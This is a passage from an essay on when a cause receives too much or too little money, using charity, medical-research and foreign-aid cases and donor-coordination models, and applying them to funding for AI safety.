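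AMF did find ways to spend the money. In 2014 it agreed to pay about $2 million for 676,000 nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*). By December it had committed $10.3 million of the roughly $12.5 million it had at the start of the year (Giving What We Can, *Our recommended charities for the year*, 2014). GiveWell (2014) put AMF back on its list of top charities. A year later Giving What We Can (2015) expected AMF to receive $22.8 million from a single foundation and still be short of funds. GiveWell's *Top Charities' Room for More Funding* (2019) estimated that AMF needed $36 million just to continue in its current countries for two years, and AMF thought it could use tens of millions more elsewhere.

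GiveWell was therefore right that AMF couldn't spend the money in 2013, but the limit lasted only about another year. Nobody knows whether the delisting helped. It may have pushed AMF to close deals faster, but it seems at least as likely to me that the deals were coming anyway, because AMF had already improved on its 2012 approach and was bringing experienced malaria specialists into its negotiations before GiveWell acted.

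### GiveWell's own surplus

When GiveWell decided in November 2021 to hold over $110 million, it also published forecasts for the following years. It expected to have $870 million in 2022 and to find $740 million of grants above its bar. By 2025, it expected funding needs of $1.5 billion and only $960 million to meet them. It said it was not very confident in any of these numbers.

The surplus ended sooner than GiveWell had forecast, and for a different reason. GiveWell expected more than half of its 2022 funding to come from Open Philanthropy, which had tentatively committed $500 million for each of 2022 and 2023. After stock markets fell, Open Philanthropy reduced its 2022 allocation to $350 million and later planned on $100 million a year for 2023 to 2025. By July 2022, eight months after announcing the surplus, GiveWell had raised its funding bar from about 8x to about 10x and was passing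 over programmes that it would have been willing to fund in 2021.

GiveWell's judgement that it had too much money depended on its cost-effectiveness bar for funding, how many programmes its researchers could find, and what other donors would do. It understood its research capacity quite well, having grown from ten researchers in 2017 to 22, but its forecast of donations was much less reliable.

GiveWell's decision to save the $110 million was still reasonable. It calculated that even if the good its money could do fell by 10% a year, a programme that is five times as cost-effective as cash transfers today would take over 15 years to become as weak as the cash transfers it could have funded immediately. GiveWell also kept raising money because it thought pausing for a year or two would make it harder to raise money later. A donor who permanently switched to another cause after hearing about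 the surplus would have left just before GiveWell ran short of money.

### The doubling of the American medical research budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) provide most of the American government's funding for medical research. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled their annual budget from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. After that, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of doing research. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined what happened, because politicians were proposing a similar increase for physics and related fields.

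Freeman and Van Reenen judged the doubling of the NIH budget mainly by its effect on researchers' careers. They concluded that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems, especially for young scientists. While the budget was growing, universities hired researchers and built laboratories because they expected more grants. The new researchers then needed grants of their own just as growth stopped. The success rate of applications for NIH research grants fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

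Success rates can fall sharply even when nobody cuts the budget, because most of each year's money is already committed to grants from earlier years. Suppose every grant lasts four years and an agency's budget has been growing by 14.5% a year, roughly the NIH's rate during the doubling. In the last year of growth, the budget rises from $100 million to $114.5 million. Expiring grants free up about $20 million, so the agency has nearly $35 million for new ones. The next year the budget stays at $114.5 million, so the only money for new grants is the $23 million or so from expiring ones. That is a third less than the year before, just as the people hired during the boom are applying.

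But this is evidence that the budget changed too abruptly, not that $27 billion was too much. Congress might have avoided much of the trouble by reaching the same level over ten years. Freeman and Van Reenen also did not measure the value of the extra discoveries, which could have justified a lot of disruption to careers.

Some of the extra money in a boom like this goes to higher pay for work that researchers would have done anyway. Austan Goolsbee (1998) studied this effect in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*. Most research spending goes to salaries, and a new scientist takes years to train. If the number of scientists were fixed, spending 10% more on salaries would raise pay by 10% and buy no extra research.

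Extra funding buys some additional research as well as raising researchers' pay, because the supply of researchers is not completely fixed. Goolsbee used survey data on American workers' pay and found that federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers significantly, most of all in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that people who ignore this rise in pay may overstate what research spending achieves by 30% to 50%. On that estimate, a 10% increase in spending buys only about 7% or 8% more research and raises pay by 2% or 3%.

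The government tends to spend more on defence research when private defence firms are also hiring, so it is hard to be sure how much of the rise in pay it caused. Higher pay can still help a field by keeping good scientists from leaving for other professions and by persuading students to enter, although the students' work arrives years later. For a donor who wants results soon, Goolsbee's estimate is a warning that a field's spending can grow much faster than its output.

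### Foreign aid and economic growth

Some economists have tried to find the point of absolute saturation for whole countries, where another dollar of aid adds nothing to economic growth. They usually compare many countries over several decades and fit a formula of this kind:

extra growth = b·a − c·a²

Here a is the aid a country receives as a percentage of its national income, and b and c are estimated from the data. If b and c are both positive, each further increase in aid adds less growth than the last, and the total effect peaks when a = b/(2c). Beyond that peak, more aid is associated with slower growth.

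Michael Clemens and Steven Radelet (2003) reviewed these estimates in *The Millennium Challenge Account* to help decide how much a new American fund of $5 billion a year could usefully give to each country. The estimates of the peak ranged from 15% to 45% of national income. For a country with an income of $10 billion, additional aid could therefore stop being useful anywhere from $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year.

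A made-up example shows why the range is so wide. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.01, the peak comes when aid is 15% of national income. If c is a third as large, it comes at 45%. But for a country receiving aid worth 5% of its income, the two formulas predict nearly the same extra growth, about 1.3 and 1.4 percentage points. Growth in poor countries varies from year to year by far more than this difference for other reasons. Data from countries that receive typical amounts of aid are therefore little help in locating the peak, and the estimate depends on the few countries that receive a great deal, many of them tiny or recovering from a war.

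A more basic problem is that donors often give more to countries in trouble, so a country with a lot of aid and slow growth may have received the aid because it was growing slowly. Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian (2008) tried to correct for this in *Aid and Growth* and found little reliable evidence that aid affects growth in either direction. David Roodman (2007), in *The Anarchy of Numbers*, retested several well-known results and found most of them fragile when he changed the sample or the definitions. If economists can't reliably measure how aid affects growth, they can't identify the level at which more aid starts to reduce it.

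Growth is also a narrow measure of what aid does. A malaria programme can save thousands of children without visibly affecting national income for decades. Of the five cases, only this one has direct estimates of absolute saturation, but its evidence is also the weakest. I would not use the 15% figure as a limit for foreign aid, let alone as an analogy for another field.

### Which of these problems AI safety shares

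The most important similarity is the shortage of experienced people. Aid agencies lacked managers after the tsunami, GiveWell lacked researchers, and AI safety lacks people who can supervise newcomers and judge grants. But Goolsbee's estimate does not apply directly to AI safety, because he studied most of the scientists and engineers in a country, whose number cannot rise quickly. AI safety is small compared with the software industry, so a safety organisation can hire engineers from ordinary companies even if the total number of engineers stays the same.

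The supply of senior safety researchers is much closer to fixed. If many donors fund new groups at once, the groups will probably bid for the same few dozen possible leaders, as international agencies in Aceh bid for local staff. Each hire then helps the field less than it helps the group, because another group misses out. AI companies also compete for these people, so raising pay may partly serve to keep researchers who would otherwise have left. That can be money well spent, but it doesn't add anyone to the field. AI systems that can do research might eventually ease the shortage.

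Some AI safety work, like AMF's work, depends on someone else's permission. A group that wants to test an unreleased AI model needs the cooperation of the company that built it, and a larger grant does not guarantee that. Researchers who study models that anyone can download do not have this problem. Testing groups may therefore be unable to spend more money while other groups in the field still can.

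AI safety looks more exposed than medical research to a sudden fall in funding. A few donors provide much of the money, and some of the largest new fortunes consist of shares in AI companies, so several donors could become poorer in the same month. The field has already been through one such fall, when FTX collapsed. But private donors can plan their spending years ahead, which the NIH mostly cannot do because Congress sets their budget each year. A foundation with $500 million for AI safety can spend $100 million a year for five years and tell grantees so in advance. If it spends $250 million a year for two years and then stops, it is likely to repeat the NIH's trouble, with new organisations all looking for money at the same time and no other funder able to take over their grants.

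Forecasts of a surplus were wrong, or soon out of date, in two of the five cases. AMF needed more money within about two years of its delisting, and GiveWell's surplus was gone in months. MSF's forecast was right. MSF was estimating the cost of a limited job that its own staff were about to do, whereas GiveWell had to predict the decisions of a donor whose wealth rose and fell with the stock market. AI safety is more like GiveWell's case, because the job has no agreed end and much of the expected money is still in pledges and shares. Five cases are too few to show how often such forecasts fail, but they are a good reason not to close an organisation or leave the field because of a forecast surplus.

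MSF's experience is also a reason to keep gifts flexible. It could move most of its surplus to other emergencies only because it asked its donors and they agreed. If a donor restricts a large gift to one kind of AI safety work, to be spent in one year, it is harder to redirect the money when the organisation can't find people to do that work.

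## Why many donors can together give too much or too little

Some people kept giving to MSF for the 2004 tsunami after it said it had enough money. They knew the disaster was real but had only a rough idea of how much everyone else was giving, so they were not necessarily careless.

If donors knew much more than that, with the same aims and funding bar, agreement about the returns curve, and immediate news of every gift, none of them would give past relative saturation. For example, if a field's marginal value is 100/x units of good per $1 million once it has received x million dollars, and the donors' bar is 2 units, relative saturation comes at $50 million. At $49 million someone will still give, because 100/49 is slightly more than 2, but at $50 million they will all turn to their best alternative. This holds for any number of donors, provided they have $50 million between them. If they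 become richer, they may lower their bar and stop later, but they still won't give past the new saturation point.

A lot of money is not enough to cause over-funding. Anyone who predicts over-funding also needs to explain what donors will not know, or how their aims differ. Many of the same problems can instead leave a field under-funded.

### Donors who could keep the money

Economists who study public goods mostly worry about too little giving, because the people in their models could also spend the money on themselves. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), each person divides their money between private consumption and gifts to a public good. They care about the total amount of the good but not who paid for it, and treat everyone else's gifts as fixed.

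For example, suppose ten people have $1 million each, and each person's satisfaction is

0.9·ln(own consumption) + 0.1·ln(total gifts)

Anyone who had to pay for the public good alone would give $100,000. If all ten people had to give the same amount, they would also prefer $100,000 each, for a total of $1 million. But if the other nine each give $100,000, the tenth does better by giving nothing. Gifts stop changing only when each person gives about $11,000, because nobody then wants to give more or less. The total is then about $110,000, barely more than one person would have given alone.

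*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) uses diagrams of the model to show that the problem doesn't depend on special numbers. With two people, whenever gifts settle above zero, some other arrangement would make both better off. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists some stranger results. Moving $5,000 from one of the ten people to another leaves total gifts unchanged, because the person who loses the money cuts their gift to about $6,000 and the person who receives it raises theirs to about $16,000. If a government taxes the givers and spends the money on the same public good, they reduce their gifts by the full amount of the tax.

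This applies mainly to people still deciding whether to give their money away. It matters less for money already set aside for charity, since a donor who counts every beneficiary equally doesn't mind that strangers get most of the benefit. But a favourite cause can have the same effect as private consumption. If ten donors all care about AI safety, and each also cares about a home-town university that the other nine don't care about, the arithmetic is the same and AI safety gets $110,000.

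Real people don't behave quite like this. In the model, the fraction of people who give anything shrinks to zero as the population grows. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) considers this a failure to match even the broadest facts about charity. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) adds other motives, including guilt, social pressure and "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from their own gift whatever it adds to the total.

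Warm glow reduces under-provision, but it also gives donors a reason to keep giving after a charity has enough. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) use an example formula in which warm glow has a quarter of the weight of concern for the charity's work. A donor who follows it gives half their money if nobody else gives, and at least a sixth however much others give.

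They also ran an experiment. Each participant could pay for books for a particular child whose house had suffered a serious fire, and the only other money for that child's books came from the experimenters. Moving a dollar from the participant's budget to the books made participants cut their own gift by 97 cents when the experimenters were giving little, but by only 82 cents when they were giving a lot. Donors therefore offset less of other people's money when there was more of it, which is how warm glow would lead to over-funding. But the effect was small. On average, the warm-glow motive was less than a twentieth as strong as the altruistic one, and only 9% of participants gave purely for warm glow. The experiment also had no fundraisers, who in real campaigns may keep asking for money after the need has passed.

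### Alice and Bob wait for each other

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who care only about results and would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she has no reason to give to the charity and can fund something else. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to conceal any plan to give and wait for the other to go first.

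Some invented numbers show how this can lead to either too much or too little. Alice and Bob have $1 million each. Both think that the first $1 million at their shared favourite charity does 10 units of good and the second does 1. Each rates $1 million for their own second choice at 6 units, and $1 million for the other's second choice at 3. Adding up everything the two gifts achieve, by each donor's own estimate, gives:

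| | Bob funds the shared favourite | Bob funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds the shared favourite** | 11 for each | Alice 13, Bob 16 |
| **Alice funds her second choice** | Alice 16, Bob 13 | 9 for each |

Alice prefers to do the opposite of whatever she expects Bob to do. If they have to choose in secret and both behave alike, the stable choice is for each to fund the favourite charity with probability 4/9, because neither can then gain by changing their own odds. The charity gets exactly what it needs 49% of the time, nothing 31% of the time, and twice what it needs 20% of the time. On average, Alice and Bob each rate the outcome at about 12. If they had agreed to split the gap equally and spend the rest on their second choices, each would have rated it at 14.5.

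GiveWell faced this problem in 2014, when a donor revealed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's gift towards its own target, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan secret until the other gifts were in, SCI would have received $7.3 million. By revealing the plan, the donor therefore risked the gift adding nothing to SCI's budget. GiveWell settled on a target of $6.8 million, midway between those two totals, partly so that donors would keep telling it their plans.

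Alice and Bob have this problem only because they disagree about what to fund second. If each rated both second choices at 6 units, neither would mind being the one to fund the favourite. Drescher (2015), in *Even More Reasons for Donor Coordination*, argues that donors wait each other out only when they trust their own judgement much more than other donors', and reports that this was uncommon among the donors she had talked to who gave less than €10,000 a year. It is probably more common among very rich donors, who can afford staff to help them form their own opinions.

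### Twenty donors who can't see each other's plans

Donors who agree about everything, and have no wish to conceal anything, may still collide by accident. Suppose a field has a gap of $10 million, and each of 20 donors independently gives $1 million with probability one half. On average they give exactly $10 million. The chance that exactly ten of them give is

C(20, 10) / 2^20 = 184,756 / 1,048,576

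or about 17.6%. The rest divides equally, so the total overshoots about 41% of the time and falls short about 41% of the time. When it overshoots, the average excess is $2.1 million, and there is a 13% chance of an excess of $3 million or more.

If a field depends on a few large donors, its income varies much more by chance than if the same average income came from many small donors. When n donors each independently give the same amount with probability one half, the standard deviation of the total (a measure of its typical distance from the average) is 1/√n of the average. This is 22% for 20 donors and about 2% for 2,000 donors giving $10,000 each. For two donors with $10 million each, it is 71%, and the field has a one in four chance of getting nothing and a one in four chance of getting double the average.

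How much harm such accidents do depends on the returns curve. If returns are logarithmic and relative saturation comes at $10 million, an extra $2 million still does most of the good it would have done elsewhere, and the loss is equivalent to wasting about $180,000. Falling $2 million short is equivalent to wasting about $230,000. But if the field needs the full $10 million to achieve anything, perhaps because the money is for a single large facility, then falling $1 million short wastes the $9 million given.

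### The most optimistic donor

Now let the donors see every gift but disagree about how much good the next one would do. For a single grant, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, have worked out what happens when any member of a group can act without the others' consent. Say that a project's true value is V, which is negative if the project does harm. Each of N funders makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and F(z) is the probability that an error is below z. A funder mistakes a harmful project for a good one with probability

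p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one of the N funders makes that mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the harm equals one standard deviation of the funders' errors, which are normally distributed. A single funder would approve the project 16% of the time, but if the applicant can approach five funders, at least one will approve it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased, because the applicant needs only one approval, which comes from the funder who most overestimates the project.

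The opposite problem arises when every funder has to agree, because a single refusal can block a good project. If a project is as good as the last one was harmful, but needs three funders to pay a share each, at least one of them will refuse 40% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the total amount a field receives. Suppose ten donors have the same bar and returns are logarithmic, so marginal value is A/x, where x is the total donated. Each donor estimates A with an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log terms, so about two thirds of estimates lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the true value. Each donor is rich enough to keep giving until, by their own estimate, marginal value has fallen to the bar. Donors with low estimates stop early, but the others carry on, so the total depends on the highest estimate. The largest of ten normal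 errors is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.77 in log terms here, so the field typically gets about e^0.77, or 2.2, times the right amount.

More donors make this worse, and so does a flatter returns curve, since a given error about marginal value then moves the stopping point further. These are typical totals as multiples of the right amount:

| Number of donors | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
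|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 12 |

This is relative saturation, so the surplus still does some good. If the right amount is $10 million and returns are logarithmic, the extra $12 million does about as much good as $7.9 million would have done at the bar. The loss is still far larger than the typical loss from the 20 donors' accidents. Differing estimates also push the total upwards, whereas hidden plans can leave it either too high or too low.

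The calculation relies on some strong assumptions, and the least realistic may seem to be that each donor could fund the whole field alone. If each of the ten donors could give only half of what the field needs, and the most optimistic gave first, the top two would run out of money and the third would set the total at about 1.4 times the right amount. If the cautious donors gave first, the optimists would still have money left, and the total would climb back to nearly 2.2 times the right amount. In AI safety, though, one donor could conceivably fund the whole field. At the listing price, the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders average $16 billion each, over 100 times what Coefficient Giving granted for technical AI safety in 2025, though much of the pledged money may never reach the field.

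Another assumption is that donors learn nothing from one another. Auction bidders face the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore asks what the item is probably worth if their own estimate turns out to be the highest, and bids less. In the funding example, each of the ten donors could divide their estimate of the right total by 2.2. The most optimistic donor would then stop giving at about the right total on average, even if the donors never spoke to each other.

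Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious funders of a single project should be when harmful projects are as common as good ones and funders' errors in estimating a project's value are as large as the differences between projects. With two funders, each should fund the project only if they estimate its value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four funders, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

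Donors can do better still by sharing their estimates. The average of the ten estimates has an error of about 0.16 in log terms, so a total based on it would fall within about 17% of the right amount two times in three. Donors also reveal some of this information when they decline to give. If nine well-informed donors with plenty of money left have all stopped giving to a field, the tenth should seriously consider that the field may have enough.

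However, it is often hard to tell why a funder has refused a project. A foundation may have spent its budget, had a higher bar, or never looked at the application properly, and none of these reasons is much evidence about the project. A donor in 2015 who took most foundations' lack of interest in AI safety as a careful judgement against it would have given nothing to the field.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that criticises the whole argument, notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support them. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their contemporaries' disapproval. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if societies were already too deferential for other reasons, the curse could have done some good by offsetting this. Their reply is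 reasonable, but it means a donor has to judge whether funders in a particular field already defer to each other too much or too little. The case for ignoring other people's refusals is stronger for the first $1 million in a field that few funders have examined than for the last $100 million in one that many have.

### Shared advisers and old figures

Donors' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Drescher noticed in 2015 that donors in effective altruism clustered around the few charities that evaluators had recommended. Many of the people who may soon give to AI safety have worked at the same company, hear the same arguments, and will probably ask the same few advisers where to give.

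Suppose half the variance in the ten donors' errors comes from something they share, such as a report they have all read. The typical total falls from 2.2 to about 1.7 times the right amount, because the donors differ less and the most optimistic is less extreme. But the shared part of the error doesn't average out, so the typical total becomes 1.2 times the right amount if that part is one standard deviation too low, and 2.5 times if it is one standard deviation too high. If the donors share the whole error, differences between them no longer push the total up, but they could easily give 40% too little or 65% too much. They might also take their agreement as confirmation, and sharing estimates would not help because they would all have made the same mistake.

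When donors don't know each other's plans, shared advice makes them give too much or too little less often, but by larger amounts. Suppose the 20 donors with $1 million each follow four advisers, five donors to an adviser, and each adviser recommends the field with probability one half. The total then overshoots only 31% of the time, but by at least $5 million when it does, and the expected excess is more than double what it would be without shared advice.

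Donors also find out about each other's gifts late, and sometimes never. If donors together give a field $5 million a month and plan to stop once its published total reaches $50 million, but the published figures are six months out of date, the field will have received $80 million by the time they stop. The overshoot is the rate of giving multiplied by the delay, so if monthly giving suddenly doubles, the overshoot doubles too, even if the delay stays the same. The donors may then all leave at once, and they will also learn six months late that the field has become short of money.

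Faster reporting can keep donors from accidentally filling the same funding gap, but GiveWell deliberately held back from it in 2014. It worried that if donors could follow every gift as it came in, each gift to a charity would lead someone else to give less, and donors would start waiting for each other to give, as Alice and Bob do. It decided to announce only when a charity looked certain to receive as much as it could use well.

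### Several projects at once

Donors can give a field the right total and still distribute it badly. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic coordination* page describes two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000. If the donors choose at random, they have a 50% chance of picking the same charity, which then has twice what it can use while the other has nothing. If 20 such donors choose at random among 20 such charities, on average about seven charities still get nothing and five get more than they can use.

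In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (2014), Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi tested how people cope with such choices. They put 240 people, mainly students at the University of Bologna, in groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. In each round, every participant received 55 tokens to keep or contribute to projects. A project succeeded only if the group gave it at least 132 tokens, 60% of their combined total, so they could fund only one. If it succeeded, everyone in the group received a return on all the contributions plus a bonus. If it fell short, the contributions were lost.

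| Projects on offer | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which a project succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37.4 | 80.6% |
| Four identical | 28.3 | 47.9% |
| Four identical, with one suggested at random | 30.2 | 63.2% |
| Four, with one better than the rest | 36.2 | 80.6% |
| Four, with one worse than the rest | 27.2 | 37.5% |

Offering people four identical projects instead of one made them give less and waste more of what they gave. In the first round, nine of the 12 groups with one project funded it, while none of the 12 groups with four projects funded any. The groups with four projects improved with practice, but in the last four rounds they still succeeded only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for groups with one project.

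Having one clearly better project removed the problem completely. The random suggestion seemed to help somewhat, although the difference from four identical projects was not statistically significant. The groups with one worse project earned less because they mostly tried to fund the three slightly better projects and couldn't settle on one. They could all have agreed on the worse project, since it was the only one of its kind, and it was exactly as good as the single project that other groups funded 80.6% of the time.

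Participants in a further version had four times as many tokens, enough for a group to fund all four projects with plenty left over. Groups funded all four in only 24% of rounds. They funded at least one project in 77% of rounds, but contributed a smaller share of their tokens than groups that could afford only one. Any one participant could have funded a whole project alone, which made it more tempting to leave the funding to others. A sudden increase in donors' wealth may therefore leave some good projects unfunded, even when there is enough money for all of them.

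AI safety donors have some advantages over these students. They can talk to each other, and a charity that raises too little can often start smaller or wait for the next donor, so the money isn't lost. Corazzini and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in which people could give one euro to a charity on a list, and a longer list did not make them less likely to give. Corazzini and colleagues think the results differ because one euro can't decide whether a large charity survives. Their experiment is therefore most relevant to new organisations that need several funders before they can open, and much less relevant to established ones looking for 10% more funding.

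Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues later gave group members different amounts of money and different preferences (*Pro-Rich and Progressive*). The groups tended to settle on the project their richest member preferred and to fund it successfully. Donors who follow the largest funder may coordinate in the same way, but they then also copy its mistakes.

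## Whether a donor should hold back because others will give

Someone who expects many other people to give to AI safety might decide to give nothing. They might justify this by considering what would happen if everybody gave, or by assuming that a rich donor will pay for anything worthwhile anyway.

### What if everyone gave?

The argument about everybody giving has two premises and a conclusion:

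1. If everyone who accepts the case for AI safety gave to it, they would waste some of the money.
2. Nobody should follow a rule that would waste money if everyone followed it.
3. So people who accept the case for AI safety should not give to it.

Whether the first premise is true depends on how many donors there are and how much they have. Suppose the next $1 million does 120/(10 + x) units of good once a field has received x million dollars, and the same money does 2 units elsewhere. Relative saturation then comes at $50 million. If 100 donors have $1 million each, they can achieve the following:

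| Donors who give to the field | Good done in the field | Good done elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 215 | 100 | 315 |
| All 100 | 288 | 0 | 288 |

The first premise is true here, since the donors lose 27 units if they all give. But they lose 115 units if they all hold back, so the second premise rules out holding back as well. With more than about 175 donors, they would lose more if they all gave than if they all held back, but they would still lose 115 units if they all held back.

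The second premise also rules out far too much. If everyone who accepts the case for mosquito nets spent their whole charity budget on nets, they would waste money too, and the same goes for any cause with diminishing returns. The premise sounds right because it works for cases like tax evasion, where the evader depends on other people continuing to pay and so can't want them all to reason the same way. But a donor who gives to a field only while it is short of money can want everyone else to follow the same rule.

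That donor follows a conditional rule, giving as long as marginal value exceeds the bar. If all 100 donors follow it and see each gift as it arrives, 50 of them give to the field and the rest fund something else, which is the best result in the table. In *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Hoffman recommends a similar rule, under which donors count the money a programme already has and any that will come whatever they do, but ignore people who would fund it only if they don't. Hoffman argues that people who find a programme already funded will usually move on to something nearly as good, and will have saved the time needed to evaluate the first one.

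The conditional rule works less well when benefits increase in large steps. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, point out that effective altruists' methods of assessing charities assume, often wrongly, that benefits vary continuously with scale. If a $10 million testing facility is useless until it is fully funded, donors need to consider whether their gift might complete the funding. Suppose ten donors could each give $1 million, the facility would produce 60 units of benefit, and $1 million would produce 2 units elsewhere. Each donor should contribute if they think the chance that the other nine will all contribute is greater than 1 in 30.

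### When donors can't see each other's gifts

A donor who can't see the total has to predict it. In the field described above, a donor who expects the others to give $20 million should give, because the next $1 million would do 4 units of good. A donor who expects $80 million should hold back, because the next $1 million would do only 1.3 units. But if all 100 donors read the same forecast of $80 million and hold back, the field gets nothing.

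The original argument is partly right. Donors who expect others to reason as they do, and can't see the results, should choose a rule by asking what would happen if all of them followed it. This gives them a reason to donate less than a lone donor would, but not to donate nothing. In this example, the best rule is for everyone to give half their money, which produces exactly $50 million without any communication. If they don't know whether there are 50 donors or 200, and think both equally likely, the best share is about 37%. The field then gets either $18 million or $73 million. Both totals miss the $50 million target, but on average the donors do better than if they all gave everything or all gave nothing.

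Birnbaum reports on the EA Forum that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area are making AI safety funding decisions on the assumption that a lot of money from other donors will arrive around the end of the year. He thinks the case against that assumption is underrated and would like someone to write it.

Expecting others to give later can also be a reason to give sooner. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30% to 50%, partly on the grounds that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI companies. For example, if a donor's shares double in value while the field's funding quadruples, and returns are logarithmic, money kept until then will do half as much good as it would do now. But if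 the other donors don't give, the donor who waited will have twice as much to spend on a field that is still short of money.

### The hidden zero problem

The argument about a rich donor does not need everyone to give. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, break the good done by a donated dollar into three factors and multiply them:

good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of the charity's budget × change in that budget per dollar donated

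Suppose a training programme does 2 units of good for each place it offers, and each extra $10,000 pays for one more place. A $10,000 gift does 2 units of good if it raises the budget by $10,000. But if a foundation has decided to top the programme up to $5 million whatever anybody else gives, it will contribute $10,000 less. The last factor, how much the budget rises per dollar donated, is then zero, and so is the product, however good the programme is. A charity evaluator will miss this if it studies only the first two factors, the good each place does and the number of places each dollar buys. Budolfson and Spears add that a factor could be negative, and the donation would then do harm.

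This argument against giving also has two premises. The first is that the rich donor will reduce its gift by the full amount (complete displacement). The second is that a gift does no good if it leaves the charity's budget unchanged.

The premise that a gift completely displaces other donors' money is often false. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, began in 2016 to give to GiveWell's top charities from a budget that did not depend on the size of their funding gaps, according to a later note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). A small gift to one of those charities would therefore have displaced little or none of Good Ventures' money, at least in the same year.

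Rich donors also can't fill some funding gaps and won't notice others. Many American political campaigns can't accept more than about $5,000 from one person, some projects are too small to be worth a foundation's time, and a donor may know a promising researcher whom no grantmaker has met. METR refuses money from the OpenAI Foundation, so that foundation can't fill METR's gap.

### Where the displaced money goes

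The more common reply accepts displacement but denies that it makes the gift useless. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an example in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021). Open Philanthropy had given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. If someone gives the centre another $1,000, its budget may grow by that amount, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy. Or Open Philanthropy may give $1,000 less in its next grant, which frees that money for its next-best project in the same area. The donor has then helped to fund that project.

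Todd explained the reasoning more fully in a comment on the EA Forum, using a toy model with invented numbers. In the model, the first $1 billion spent on reducing risks to humanity's future does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, the next $100 billion does 10, and the next $1,000 billion does 2. Money beyond that is not worth spending. The first three blocks each do the same total good, as they would with logarithmic returns, and the fourth does twice as much.

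If large donors have $10 billion, they can fund the whole first block and $9 billion of the second. Their money achieves 190 units per dollar on average, but their last dollar achieves 100. Small donors who then give $1 million between them also achieve 100 units per dollar, which is about half the large donors' average but the same as their last dollar. If another large donor then gives $10 billion, that money achieves only 19 units per dollar on average, and anyone who gives after that achieves 10. In the model, the value of a small gift therefore depends on how much the large donors will spend in total, and hardly at all on whether they have already funded a particular charity.

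In the model, displacement over time can also be harmless. Suppose the large donors plan to spend their $10 billion evenly over ten years, and small donors with $1 billion give all of it in the first year. The large donors should respond by giving only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the next nine. This cuts their first-year grants by 90%, but the field still receives $1.1 billion every year, the same as if the small donors had spread out their gifts.

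All this requires large donors to adjust their spending to their total wealth. If they fund everything above a fixed bar and leave the rest in the bank, a small gift just adds to their bank balance. Todd answers that large donors lower their bar as more money comes in, though this may take several years. That delay matters because spending was already slow. In 2021 he estimated that donors in effective altruism were spending only about 1% of their available capital each year, which he thought was too little.

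### When the reply fails

Let d be the part of each donated dollar that displaces the rich donor's money, and r the part of the displaced money that the rich donor eventually spends while it can still do good. If a dollar does m units of good at the charity and n units in the rich donor's next-best use, by the small donor's own standards, a donated dollar does

(1 − d)·m + d·r·n

units of good. The hidden zero problem is the case where d = 1 and either r or n is zero. Todd's reply assumes that r is 1 and that n is close to m. With m = 10 and 80% displacement, the results are:

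| What happens to the displaced money | r | n | Good per dollar donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for a project nearly as good | 1 | 9 | 9.2 |
| It pays for something the small donor values little | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| The rich donor spends 55% of it in time, on a project nearly as good | 0.55 | 9 | 6.0 |
| The rich donor never spends it | 0 | n/a | 2.0 |

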